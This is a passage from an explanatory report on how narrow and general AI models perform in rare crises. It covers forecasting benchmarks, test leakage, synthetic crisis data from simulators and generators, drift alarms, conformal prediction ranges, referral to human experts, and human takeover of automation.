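ForecastBench continually tests AI systems' forecasts against those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its "dataset" questions ask how regular series such as share prices will change. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. By July, a system from Cassi AI also ranked above the typical superforecaster on market questions, and its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

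AI forecasting improved quickly. In April, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its *Not So Fast* fairly objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

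A more serious problem for anyone preparing for a crisis is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of them did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. A system that copied the market would have looked excellent. But in the first hours of a crisis, there may be no market to copy, or the market may be badly wrong.

Calibration is no longer an obvious weakness of general models. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the leading models' probabilities were closer than market prices to how often events occurred. But 76% of the 1,367 events were in sports, where results are frequent and rules are stable, unlike in rare crises.

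Average scores also reveal little about rare events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cautions that a low Brier score alone does not show how much a model knows about any particular question. Suppose 5 of 100 possible shocks occur. A forecaster who gives every shock a 5% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks very good, but these forecasts give no useful warning. A second forecaster gives a 50% chance to ten shocks, including the five that occur, and 0% to the rest. These forecasts are much more useful, but their score of 0.025 is only about 0.02 better, a difference that a large set of routine questions could easily hide.

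A tester should therefore score surprising events separately and, as with record-breaking weather, choose them before knowing the outcomes. For example, the tester could use every question that the market gave less than a 10% chance a month before the outcome.

### How hindsight spoils tests on past crises

Suppose a tester asks a language model trained in 2025 to forecast Texas electricity demand for 15 February 2021, using only data up to 10 February. The model has probably read about the blackouts, so a good forecast may come from recall. Recall can make a general model score higher than a narrow model that would do better on new crises. If the general model remembers the outcomes of 30% of the test crises and gets half of the others right, it scores 65%. A narrow model that gets 60% right without any recall scores lower, but it would do better on new crises, where the general model would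 get only 50% right.

Time-series models may also have seen the test data in training, as some image models had. Zhao, Xu and Xue argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) that this makes good performance hard to distinguish from recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that additional training on older data does not help, because the model keeps what it already learned about later periods.

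Documents supplied during the test can also reveal the outcome, because a web page with an early date may include later edits. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system, which searches the web before it answers, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A later review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, notes that the test used questions whose answers were already known, and that 1.65% of the search results may have leaked information. Even that small share could matter, because the system led the superforecasters only slightly, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. A separate live test covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

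The cleanest test uses events after the training data end and records the model's answers before the outcome is known. The Middle East study used this method, but it covers only one conflict. Developers release new models every few months, so each version starts with almost no record in real crises. Narrow models are easier to test on past crises. A hospital can retrain a small risk model on data up to 2019 and test it on data from 2020, but retraining a large language model without any knowledge of COVID-19 would be extremely expensive.

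### What the mathematical results of 2026 show

Recent mathematical results are strong evidence that general models can go beyond known examples, so the general claim that AI can only interpolate between its training examples is no longer convincing. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI had released the day before, on 6 October 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Another result, on quantum computing, was the opposite of what most experts had expected, so the models were not just repeating the consensus.

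A proof differs from a crisis decision because people can check it before they rely on it. The Unique Games proof came with a version for Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, although some of the other results did not. Hardly anyone had understood the proofs when Aaronson wrote, but people still trusted those with a Lean version. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Riemann hypothesis proof that followed in November came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

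A model can be less reliable if its answers can be checked. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000 on average. In 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one correct proof, and a perfect checker would reject all the wrong ones. Without a checker, 999 of every 1,000 answers are wrong on average, and nobody can tell which. A verified proof shows that a model can solve a problem, but not how often its first answer is right, which matters to an emergency manager who may have to act on that answer.

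Some crisis decisions can be partly checked. If a general model proposes a new way to route power around a damaged line, a grid simulator can test whether any other line would overload. No simulator can confirm a forecast that a conflict will end within a week. The grid test also depends on the simulator having the right data, which a storm may have damaged, whereas the definitions in a mathematical problem stay the same while the model works on it.

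### Letting one model question the other

Many recent designs use a narrow model for the numbers and a language model to read the news. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) explains that this may be better than using a language model as the forecaster, because accuracy did not fall when researchers removed the language model from three such forecasters. It also describes an earlier test over 22 days in May 2024, in which news made a statistically clear difference only when prices exceeded $100 per megawatt-hour. This fits the idea that text helps most in unusual conditions, but the testers selected those periods using the prices that actually occurred.

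Other designs let the language model revise the forecast. In *DualCast* (2026), a fast numerical model makes a forecast and a slower model revises it using the news. Real news reduced the size of errors in eight of nine comparisons but did not always help predict whether prices would rise or fall. The paper suggests using the slow model selectively. *SEER* (2026) uses its own recent errors to decide which events to look up, and it beat purely numerical foundation models on six volatile datasets. Some of that gain may be hindsight if the language model's training data included the outcomes of those events.

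A language model can also check a forecast for faults without changing it. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed language models graphs of past data with a forecast and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. Half of the forecasts had deliberate faults. The best model scored 0.88 on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms, compared with 0.97 for a human expert. On real retail data, the forecasts it flagged had errors at least 10% larger than the others. But in a separate test with sales promotions, the models were worst at noticing that a forecast was missing a spike, the error that matters most before a crisis. Newer models may do better, although the newer ones in that study did not.

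Faulty forecasts are much rarer in practice, so most flags will be false alarms, as with missile warnings. If 2% of forecasts are faulty, and a critic catches 88% of them but wrongly flags 12% of sound ones, only 13% of its flags will be correct. For an expert who catches 97% and wrongly flags 3%, 40% will be correct. An operator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look again or hold more reserve. Letting the critic automatically replace the forecasts it flagged would do harm in most cases.

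A general model can also run several narrow ones. In *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models* (2026), a language model wrote scenarios for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. It turned each scenario into inputs for several economic models and checked whether their results were consistent, while human analysts verified the numbers. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, since an analyst can reject one assumption without discarding the rest, but the economic models may still be invalid in conditions they were never fitted to.

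Before paying for a language model, an operator should test whether it beats simpler ways of combining forecasts. In the traffic study, a rule that chose between forecasts by the time of day and week had an average weekend error of 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.8 and 26.1 for the two foundation models. Brini found that a plain average of the best foundation model and the simple formula matched the best single model, because the two made different errors.

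### Matching the model to the task

When the features of a task point to different models, speed usually has to come first, because even a better answer is useless after the deadline. The table assumes that the narrow model has good data for ordinary conditions and that a person can reject the general model's advice.

| Feature of the task | Situation | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system must act within seconds | Narrow model or fixed rule, with limits set in advance |
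| Speed | There are minutes or hours to decide | Narrow model, with a general model reading reports |
| Feedback | Results arrive quickly and mistakes are cheap | Narrow model, updated often |
| Feedback | Results arrive late or mistakes are very costly | Narrow model held fixed, with a general model looking for changed conditions |
| Novelty | The data include events with the same cause | Narrow model tested on those events |
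| Novelty | The cause is new, but reliable reports describe it | General model adjusting the narrow model's inputs |
| Checkability | A simulator or rule can test the answer before use | General model proposing options, with the check deciding |
| Checkability | Nobody can test the answer in time | Both models as advice, with a person choosing the option that is easiest to reverse |

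## Creating crisis data by simulation and generation

Narrow and general models both need crisis cases for training and testing, but the records often contain few or none. Developers can make up for this by running a simulator under extreme settings, steering it towards rare outcomes, training a generative model on past events, or giving the few real crisis cases more weight. A simulator whose equations still hold in extreme conditions can produce situations that nobody has recorded, whereas a purely learned generator may only recombine what was in its training data.

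### Running a simulator under extreme settings

A physical simulator uses known laws to calculate each moment from the one before. An agent-based simulator does the same with rules for how individual people, banks or vehicles behave. To prepare an AI system for a deep freeze, a grid operator could proceed as follows:

1. Tune the simulator until it reproduces ordinary winters.
2. Set conditions beyond the records, such as −25°C across the whole region.
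3. Run it many times, varying details such as which power station fails first.
4. Save the readings that the AI system would have received, including late and missing ones, together with what happened.
5. Train on some of the runs and keep the others for testing.

Realistic readings matter because a simulator contains the exact state of every power line, which a control room in a storm does not have.

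The runs show what could happen at −25°C but not how likely it is, because the operator chose the temperature. That is enough to find faults, but calculating expected loss also requires a frequency.

### Steering towards rare outcomes

Importance sampling makes a rare outcome common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the run under the original settings ÷ probability under the steered settings

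Suppose a small grid has three power stations. Each fails independently on 1% of winter days, and a blackout occurs if at least two fail on the same day. The operator raises each station's failure rate in the simulator to 50%.

| Stations that fail | Original probability | Steered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.03% | 12.5% | 7.76 |
| 1 | 2.94% | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.0297% | 37.5% | 0.000792 |
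| 3 | 0.0001% | 12.5% | 0.000008 |

In 1,000 steered runs, about 375 have two failures and 125 have three. The estimated chance of a blackout is the sum of their weights divided by the number of runs:

(375 × 0.000792 + 125 × 0.000008) ÷ 1,000 = 0.000298

That is about one day in 3,400, with a typical error of 4%. Without steering, the same precision would take about two million runs.

The weights correct for the steering but not for mistakes in the simulator. Suppose that on one day in 500, a deep freeze gives every station a 50% chance of failing, and that on other days the chance is 0.9%. Each station still fails on about 1% of days, but blackouts are four times as likely as estimated. Even a model that reproduces the correlations between failures can generate severe scenarios through the wrong mechanism, according to *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026).

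In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) steered a weather simulator toward heatwaves by copying selected runs, because such a simulator has no single failure rate to raise. They started 400 runs of a fairly simple physics-based climate model in early July. At set times, a fast learned model forecast how close each run would come to a heatwave in early August. The algorithm then copied the promising runs, ended others and adjusted how much each remaining run counted. In the simplest version of this method, if one run becomes four, each copy counts a quarter as much.

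The 400 steered runs gave accurate odds for heatwaves in France and the US Midwest as rare as once in 50,000 years, judging by a comparison with 50,000 unsteered runs. Without steering, 400 runs were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The learned model alone gave wrong odds even for heatwaves expected about once a decade, although its forecasts were good enough for choosing which runs to copy. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether the climate model's rarest heatwaves match real ones.

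### Generating storms from past storms

A developer can build a generator by training a model to reproduce the patterns of complete past events, then requesting severe examples and discarding any that are physically impossible. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to rain in southeast Texas. Its model, StormGen, was trained on ten years of hourly rainfall maps. Given the first hours of a storm and a description of what to generate, StormGen produces the remaining hours. Complete storms are useful because the timing and location of rain affect flooding. In the paper's flood model, 429 mm of rain in 24 hours typically caused a peak flow of between 4,100 and 10,100 cubic metres per second, depending on which historical storm's pattern the rain followed.

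Tsao and colleagues tested StormGen on storms outside its training data by withholding all 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. They then generated 32 versions of each. The model received the storm's initial rainfall and a request for an extreme storm, but not the storm's duration or peak. The researchers had defined "extreme" using only the training data. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and the actual peak rainfall, and this share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

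For Harvey, the model received one hour of rainfall from around the time the hurricane reached land. Across 64 versions, the median rainfall over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. One version in ten exceeded about 460 mm.

StormGen did better than the weather model that was trained without strong cyclones and could not forecast them, but its task was easier. The weather model had to predict that a storm would become extreme, whereas StormGen was instructed to generate an extreme storm. StormGen's training data may also have included some storms just as long and others just as intense, so it may have combined features already in that data. The result supports using StormGen to create severe test cases, but not to predict when such storms will occur.

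StormGen does not show how often storms like the ones it generates occur. Its storms tend to be too long and too wet, and Tsao and colleagues say their frequency and size need correcting before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities. The paper also reports that extra scenarios covered more of the possible floods, but that experiment used altered historical storms, not StormGen's output.

### Giving real crises more weight

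A developer can also reweight real cases by the ratio of their expected frequency in use to their frequency in the records. A few crisis cases then dominate, and a simple formula measures the effect. With weights *w*, the data carry about as much information as this number of equally weighted cases:

effective number of cases = (Σ *w*)² ÷ Σ *w*²

If reweighting raises 100 crisis cases in a dataset of 10,000 from 1% to 30% of the total weight, the effective sample size falls to about 1,050.

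Driving data show why some real crises are worth including in training data. Recorded drives nearly always end safely, so a model trained on them learns to predict safe outcomes even in dangerous situations. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on two existing world models, which generate video of what will happen next from a camera image and a planned path. When started half a second before each of 100 real crashes, one model generated a collision in only 9% of cases and the other in only 12%. In many of the other cases, the car left its planned path, the gap to the other vehicle never closed, or the other vehicle vanished.

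The researchers trained a new model with about half its samples drawn from a collection of accident videos. The new model generated a collision in 86% of cases, but the researchers also changed the training method to emphasise other road users, so the data may not explain the whole gain. On 50 ordinary clips from the same collection, the new model generated false collisions in four (8%), compared with one (2%) for each of the older models. These counts are too small to measure the difference well.

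A test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy gives a better idea of the trade-off. At 30 moments before the dummy began to cross, the new model's videos led to three needless decisions to brake, while one older model's videos led to none. At 30 moments after it began to cross, the new model's videos led to a decision to brake every time, and the older model's did so nine times. A person drove the van slowly throughout, so these decisions did not control it.

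Giving crashes extra weight in training also makes the model overestimate the probability of a crash, so the developer has to rescale its estimates. The same would happen with a missile detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and quiet days.

### Generated driving scenes

In February, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. The Waymo model produces camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users or make the car take a different route. Waymo showed scenes with a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac.

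These demonstrations show that Waymo can generate such scenes, but a convincing video of a flooded street is not evidence that its cars will stop at one. Waymo's announcement included no figures for how much the scenes improve its cars' driving on the road. Two months later, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater and drove into it. This does not prove that the simulations failed, because Waymo did not say in the announcement which scenes it had used for training.

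Realism scores do not show whether a generator can produce useful crisis data. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025), which simulates city traffic using Waymo's open dataset, measures realism by how closely its traffic statistics match recorded ones. A generator could score well on this measure by reproducing ordinary traffic and still be useless for simulating emergencies.

The best measured gains come from other simulators. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) studied two driving models that steer directly from camera images. In about 96% of one model's simulated collisions, it had detected the other vehicle but planned a bad response. The researchers searched for manoeuvres by another car that would make each model crash, then tried to calculate a safe escape for each scene. They discarded the 15% of scenes with no escape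 and trained each model on 50 of the rest, mixed with ordinary driving.

Scenes designed against each model reduced its collision rate in a separate simulator, from 28.0% to 12.2% for one model and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other. Collision rates on ordinary recorded drives hardly changed. Scenes designed against the first model reduced the second model's collision rate by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 for scenes designed against the second model. *CriticalScenes* (2026) also found that the benefit of generated scenes differed substantially between two driving models. A developer should therefore repeat the test after changing the model.

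### Synthetic market crises

In *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks*, Serruya and Katz (2026) generated year-long paths for six variables, including interest rates and market volatility. Their generator favoured paths for which a separate model predicted large falls in American share prices. For each of three past crises, they trained that model only on earlier data. The 50 paths rated most dangerous had an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with what actually happened, depending on the crisis, and the best single path had a correlation of 0.56.

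The generator therefore captured part of each crisis. But to keep the paths plausible, the researchers did not allow monthly changes larger than those in the training data, so the generator could produce a long slump but not a month worse than any in that data. The return predictor was also weak. In two of the three crises, its errors were larger than those from always predicting the average return.

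Training on synthetic crashes may help a trading system. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (Choudhary, Orra and Thakur, 2025) tested such a system from January 2024 to July 2025, a period that included the market shock over American tariffs. The system's largest fall from a peak was 15.8%, compared with 20.3% when it was trained without synthetic crashes. A portfolio based on a standard formula from 1952 had a smaller largest fall, 11.9%, but earned much less. The evidence is weak because it covers a single period, and because one passage in the paper lists 2025 among the crises whose patterns helped in training, which would mean that the system was not tested on an unseen crisis.

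### How made-up crises mislead

Simulated people may behave too calmly in a crisis. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) examined scenarios economists had built with FRB/US, the US Federal Reserve's model of the economy. The model has no fire sales, bank runs or spirals of falling collateral values, so even the adverse scenarios stayed close to the central forecast and barely covered the worst outcomes. Even a larger initial shock would not produce a bank run in this model. An AI system trained on such scenarios could learn that markets absorb large shocks smoothly.

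Physical simulators have a similar problem when they leave something out. A grid simulator without ice on turbine blades would have overestimated wind power in Texas in 2021, no matter how low the operator set the temperature. *Physics-Aware LLM-Based Probabilistic Wind Power Scenario Generation under Extreme Icing Conditions* (2026) proposes a compromise in which physical constraints limit the scenarios that a learned generator produces. This can rule out impossible scenarios but does not ensure that the generator produces every dangerous one.

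Training on crises can also reduce accuracy on ordinary days, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much more harmful a crisis error is than an ordinary one. The invented model from the discussion of expected loss runs for 8,750 ordinary hours and 10 crisis hours a year. Suppose synthetic data cut its crisis error rate from 20% to 15% but raised its ordinary error rate from 1% to 1.2%. If each ordinary error counts as one unit of loss, the additional ordinary errors add 17.5 units a year. The reduction in crisis errors saves 500 units if a crisis error is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, but only 5 units if it is 10 times as harmful.

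Circularity is the hardest problem to notice. A model trained on a simulator's output can learn that simulator's peculiarities and then do well on a test that shares them. For example, Seyam and colleagues trained their second driving model on scenes made by the method behind a test called Challenger, then measured collisions both in Challenger and in a separate simulator.

| Added training scenes | Collisions in Challenger | Collisions in the separate simulator |
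|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67% | 37.5% |
| Made by Challenger's method | 0.63% | 38.8% |
| Designed against this model | 1.02% | 19.2% |

The scenes that produced the best results on Challenger did not improve safety in the separate simulator. This is partly because Challenger compares the model's plan with a recorded path that does not change in response to the other car, so a model can lose points for swerving to safety.

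Simulated testing can also be circular when the simulator shares components with the system it tests. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one foundation model that supports the driving software, the simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving. If that model represents floods incorrectly, all three could have the same error, and only evidence from real roads would reveal it.

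### Keeping one real crisis out

The most convincing check is to test on a real crisis that influenced neither the AI system nor the simulator. A grid operator could use the Texas freeze of 2021 in this way:

1. Remove February 2021 from the AI system's training data, the generator's training data and the records used to tune the simulator.
2. Train two copies of the AI system, one with the synthetic crises and one with the same amount of extra ordinary data.
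3. Fix the alarm thresholds and all other settings.
4. Run both copies once on the real freeze, using only the inputs available at the time.
5. Compare them on several ordinary winters as well, to find out what the synthetic data cost.

If the synthetic copy does better on simulated freezes but not on the real one, it has probably learned patterns specific to the simulator. If the developer then adjusts the simulator and tries again, they have used the real freeze for tuning and need a different crisis for the next test.

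Withholding data about a past crisis does not remove what a simulator's builders know about it. An engineer who builds a grid simulator today knows that the 2021 blackouts cut power to gas facilities, and will probably include that link. Testing the simulator on that crisis would then overstate how well one built in 2020 could have anticipated it. Using a version saved before the crisis avoids this problem. A large video generator may also have been trained on footage of the withheld disaster, just as a language model may have been trained on text about it.

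Withholding one crisis also gives only one trial. If the records contain several crises, the developer can repeat the whole procedure, withholding a different one each time, and report the worst result along with the average. Tests on a second simulator can add cases if the tester reports them separately. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) offers a design worth copying, testing a driving model on 616 dangerous scenes from the generator that supplied its training data, 640 from another generator, 559 unedited versions of the original scenes and 60 real driving logs. A gain that appears only in the first 616 scenes probably comes from training and testing on the same generator, and more hard braking in the unedited scenes would show that the model has become too cautious.

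## Detecting the shift and handing over control

A system that has passed tests on simulated crises and on crises withheld from its training data may still face one that nobody simulated. Its operator has to notice the change while the system is running, and can do this by monitoring its inputs and outputs and the outcomes.

Inputs are available at once. A common measure in finance is the population stability index, which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's old and new share:

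index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Firms typically treat an index value above 0.2 as a significant shift, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). In the invented surgical example from the pandemic discussion, emergencies rose from 20% to 40% of cases and the error rate doubled. The index would be 0.196, just below the threshold for an alarm.

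Outputs, such as a hospital's alert rate, are also available immediately, but a change in them may be a correct response to new conditions, as it may have been for the sepsis alerts. Some tools estimate a model's accuracy from its predicted probabilities. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, those probabilities become wrong, and the tools typically overestimate accuracy.

Outcomes are the only direct evidence of errors, but they arrive last. After an alarm, the operator can restrict the system to cases it still handles well, retrain it if new outcomes arrive quickly, or switch to the fallback, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts.

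### How long an alarm takes

An alarm based on outcomes has to distinguish a real rise in the error rate from a run of bad luck. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running score that starts at zero and changes after each outcome *x*:

new score = max(0, old score + ln[*p*₁(*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*x*)])

Here *p*₀ is the probability of that outcome at the normal error rate, and *p*₁ is its probability at the higher rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the test to language models that start making things up and describes it as the rule with the shortest possible delay.

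Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 5% to 20%, and the operator sets the alarm at odds of 1,000 to 1, a score of ln 1,000 = 6.9. Each error adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.05) = 1.39 to the score, and each correct answer subtracts ln(0.95 ÷ 0.80) = 0.17. After the jump, the score rises by an average of 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.14 per outcome and reaches 6.9 after about 50 outcomes. Smaller rises in the error rate take much longer to detect, even if the operator tunes the test to them.

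| Error rate rises from 5% to | Outcomes needed, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 335 |
| 20% | About 50 |
| 40% | About 12 |

At 100 cases a day, the model handles the 50 cases the alarm needs in half a day. But if outcomes arrive a month late, the alarm does too. By then the model has handled about 3,050 cases and made about 610 errors, roughly 460 more than normal. A crisis that lasted three weeks would already be over. A better statistical test can't remove this delay, because it comes from waiting for outcomes. If specialists supplied outcomes sooner by checking a random 25 cases each day, the alarm would take about two days.

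*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model that gradually got worse. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began, but when they arrived a month late, it never went off during the simulation. Monitoring the inputs did not help, because the most important ones showed no detectable shift. Input alarms work better when the inputs do change. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) applied a cumulative-sum test to the distance between old and new recordings, which requires no diagnoses. Such an alarm can come early, but it shows only that the recordings have changed.

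### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Out-of-distribution detection scores each case separately and flags those that look too unfamiliar. Some detectors use the model's confidence and flag an image if no category gets a high probability. Others use the list of numbers, called features, that the network computes from each image, and measure how far they are from the features typical of each training category.

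Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither distance scores nor confidence scores measure whether a case comes from a new distribution. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. A confidence score can produce the opposite error by flagging a familiar but ambiguous image. Using only the most informative features raised the AUC by over 10 points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image could be worse for another, and nobody can select the right ones in advance for an unprecedented crisis.

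Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would flag some correct results and miss some errors. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot tests in which successful attempts could also look unlike the reference examples. A score designed to detect failure had an average AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for a method that sampled the robot's possible actions, although the sampling method caught failures earlier on average. In the pandemic, a fever was a familiar input with a new meaning, so a system could misinterpret it without detecting anything unfamiliar.

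Before relying on a detector, an operator should run it on past stressed cases and measure what share of the model's errors it flags and what share of its correct answers. If it flags half of each, a flag gives no information about whether an answer is wrong.

### Ranges that hold until conditions change

Conformal prediction gives each forecast a range based on the sizes of past errors. Suppose a grid operator has 99 past demand forecasts for days its model did not train on. It sorts their errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 900 MW. Every new forecast then gets a range of plus or minus 900 MW. If the new day is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that the range contains the outcome. This works for any model, although a poor one gets a wide range.

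The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A crisis breaks that condition. The 90% is also an average, so the ranges could contain the true value on 91% of ordinary days and on none of the 1% of days with a heatwave.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 uncertainty quantification methods on seven engineering datasets in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. In the mild shifts, new cases still overlapped with old ones. The severe shifts included predicting a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours from data on cooler ones. The predicted ranges were meant to contain 95% of outcomes. For four conformal methods, the table gives the share of outcomes the ranges contained and the ranges' average width as a share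 of the full spread of outcomes.

| Conformal method | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for every case | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Width varies with the case | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Width grows away from the training data | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Past errors reweighted, can decline to answer | 96% | 95% | 88% of answered cases | 36% |

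Under severe shift, the ranges from the 11 methods that always gave one contained the true value 40–75% of the time. The method that could decline to give a range declined in 85% of severe cases on average. Declining was usually right, since the old data contained little information about the new conditions, but it leaves someone else to make most of the decisions.

Some prediction ranges failed because models based on decision trees give the same answer for everything beyond the edge of their data. Two such models, trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing, predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40% glazing. The actual average was 25.4, and the models' ranges contained at most 4% of the outcomes. Another test covered an air-quality sensor's first winter. Almost all the sensor's readings stayed within the limits seen in training, but the share of outcomes within one method's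 prediction ranges fell to 69–74% from December to March. There was no sign of this drop in tests on the months before December.

### What adaptive ranges restore

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the range after every outcome:

new half-width = old half-width + *γ* × (*m* − *α*)

where *m* is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, *α* is the target miss rate and *γ* sets the size of the steps. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 100 MW, each miss widens the range by 90 MW on either side and each success narrows it by 10 MW. The width settles when there is one miss for every nine successes.

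As *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) explains, this controls the long-run average miss rate. It does not guarantee that the next range will contain the outcome. Ten misses during a ten-day freeze and none on 90 ordinary days would meet the 10% target exactly. Widening the range from 900 to 1,800 MW would also take at least ten misses in a row.

*Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) examined electricity prices after Australia's market moved to five-minute settlement in October 2021. A range set before the change to contain the price 90% of the time did so on only 51.5% of the next 400 days. Restarting the adaptive method on the announced date, which most crises don't have, improved the average miss rate. But 50 days after the change, every method's current range still missed the 90% target by at least 45 percentage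 points when tested on the days that followed.

Newer methods may recover faster. In simulations with abrupt shifts, the method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) kept coverage near 90%, while the others had difficulty doing so. Late outcomes remain a problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports that the guarantee for adaptive ranges weakens as the delay grows.

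### Refusing, slowing down or widening the margin

A system that refuses a case passes it to a person. This is worthwhile if

(system's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of the referral

Referring a case to an expert adds a wait, which grows as more cases join the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the penalty for referral depend on how busy the experts are. Experts' error rates also change, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) proposes referral rules that adapt as fatigue affects an expert's accuracy.

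Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans a day and refers 5% of them to a radiologist, who needs five minutes for each. The referrals take about four hours. If a shift in the data makes the model refer 85%, they take about 71 hours, a full day's work for nine radiologists. A single radiologist would fall behind by about 750 scans a day, and urgent cases would wait with the rest. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar overload during the San Francisco blackout. A hospital can limit the damage by ranking referrals by how much harm an error would do, and by deciding in advance what happens to scans that nobody has time to check.

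Slowing down is better when extra time makes an error less harmful or easier to catch. A car can drive more slowly in heavy rain, and an AI agent can wait for a second check before it deletes a file. When a task cannot stop, it can continue with a wider margin. A grid operator still needs a demand forecast during a freeze, so it can keep using the model and hold more power in reserve. The operator has to decide how much more partly by judgement, because the ranges above are least reliable in those conditions.

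### What happens when people take over

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may do something else but must take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on this handover. In one analysis it describes, drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds after the request to make their first deliberate input, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 620 metres in 19.8. Some drivers take far longer than average, so a time limit based on the average is too short for them. However, drivers may dismiss very early requests as false alarms.

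A person's first control input after taking over does not show that they understand the situation. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, is the best-known example, although its automation did not use machine learning. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed when the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The captain was resting. Within 11 seconds of the disconnection, one of the two copilots announced that they had lost the speed readings, but neither started the procedure for that fault.

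The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, the crew needed to lower the nose. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

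The BEA listed destabilising control inputs among the causes. FlightGlobal quotes the BEA as saying that startle and emotional shock contributed to the excessive inputs, and that a lack of training in high-altitude handling made the problem worse. The airspeed fault was temporary, but the crew's response to it led to the accident. This does not show that the autopilot would have done better, since it had disconnected for lack of reliable data.

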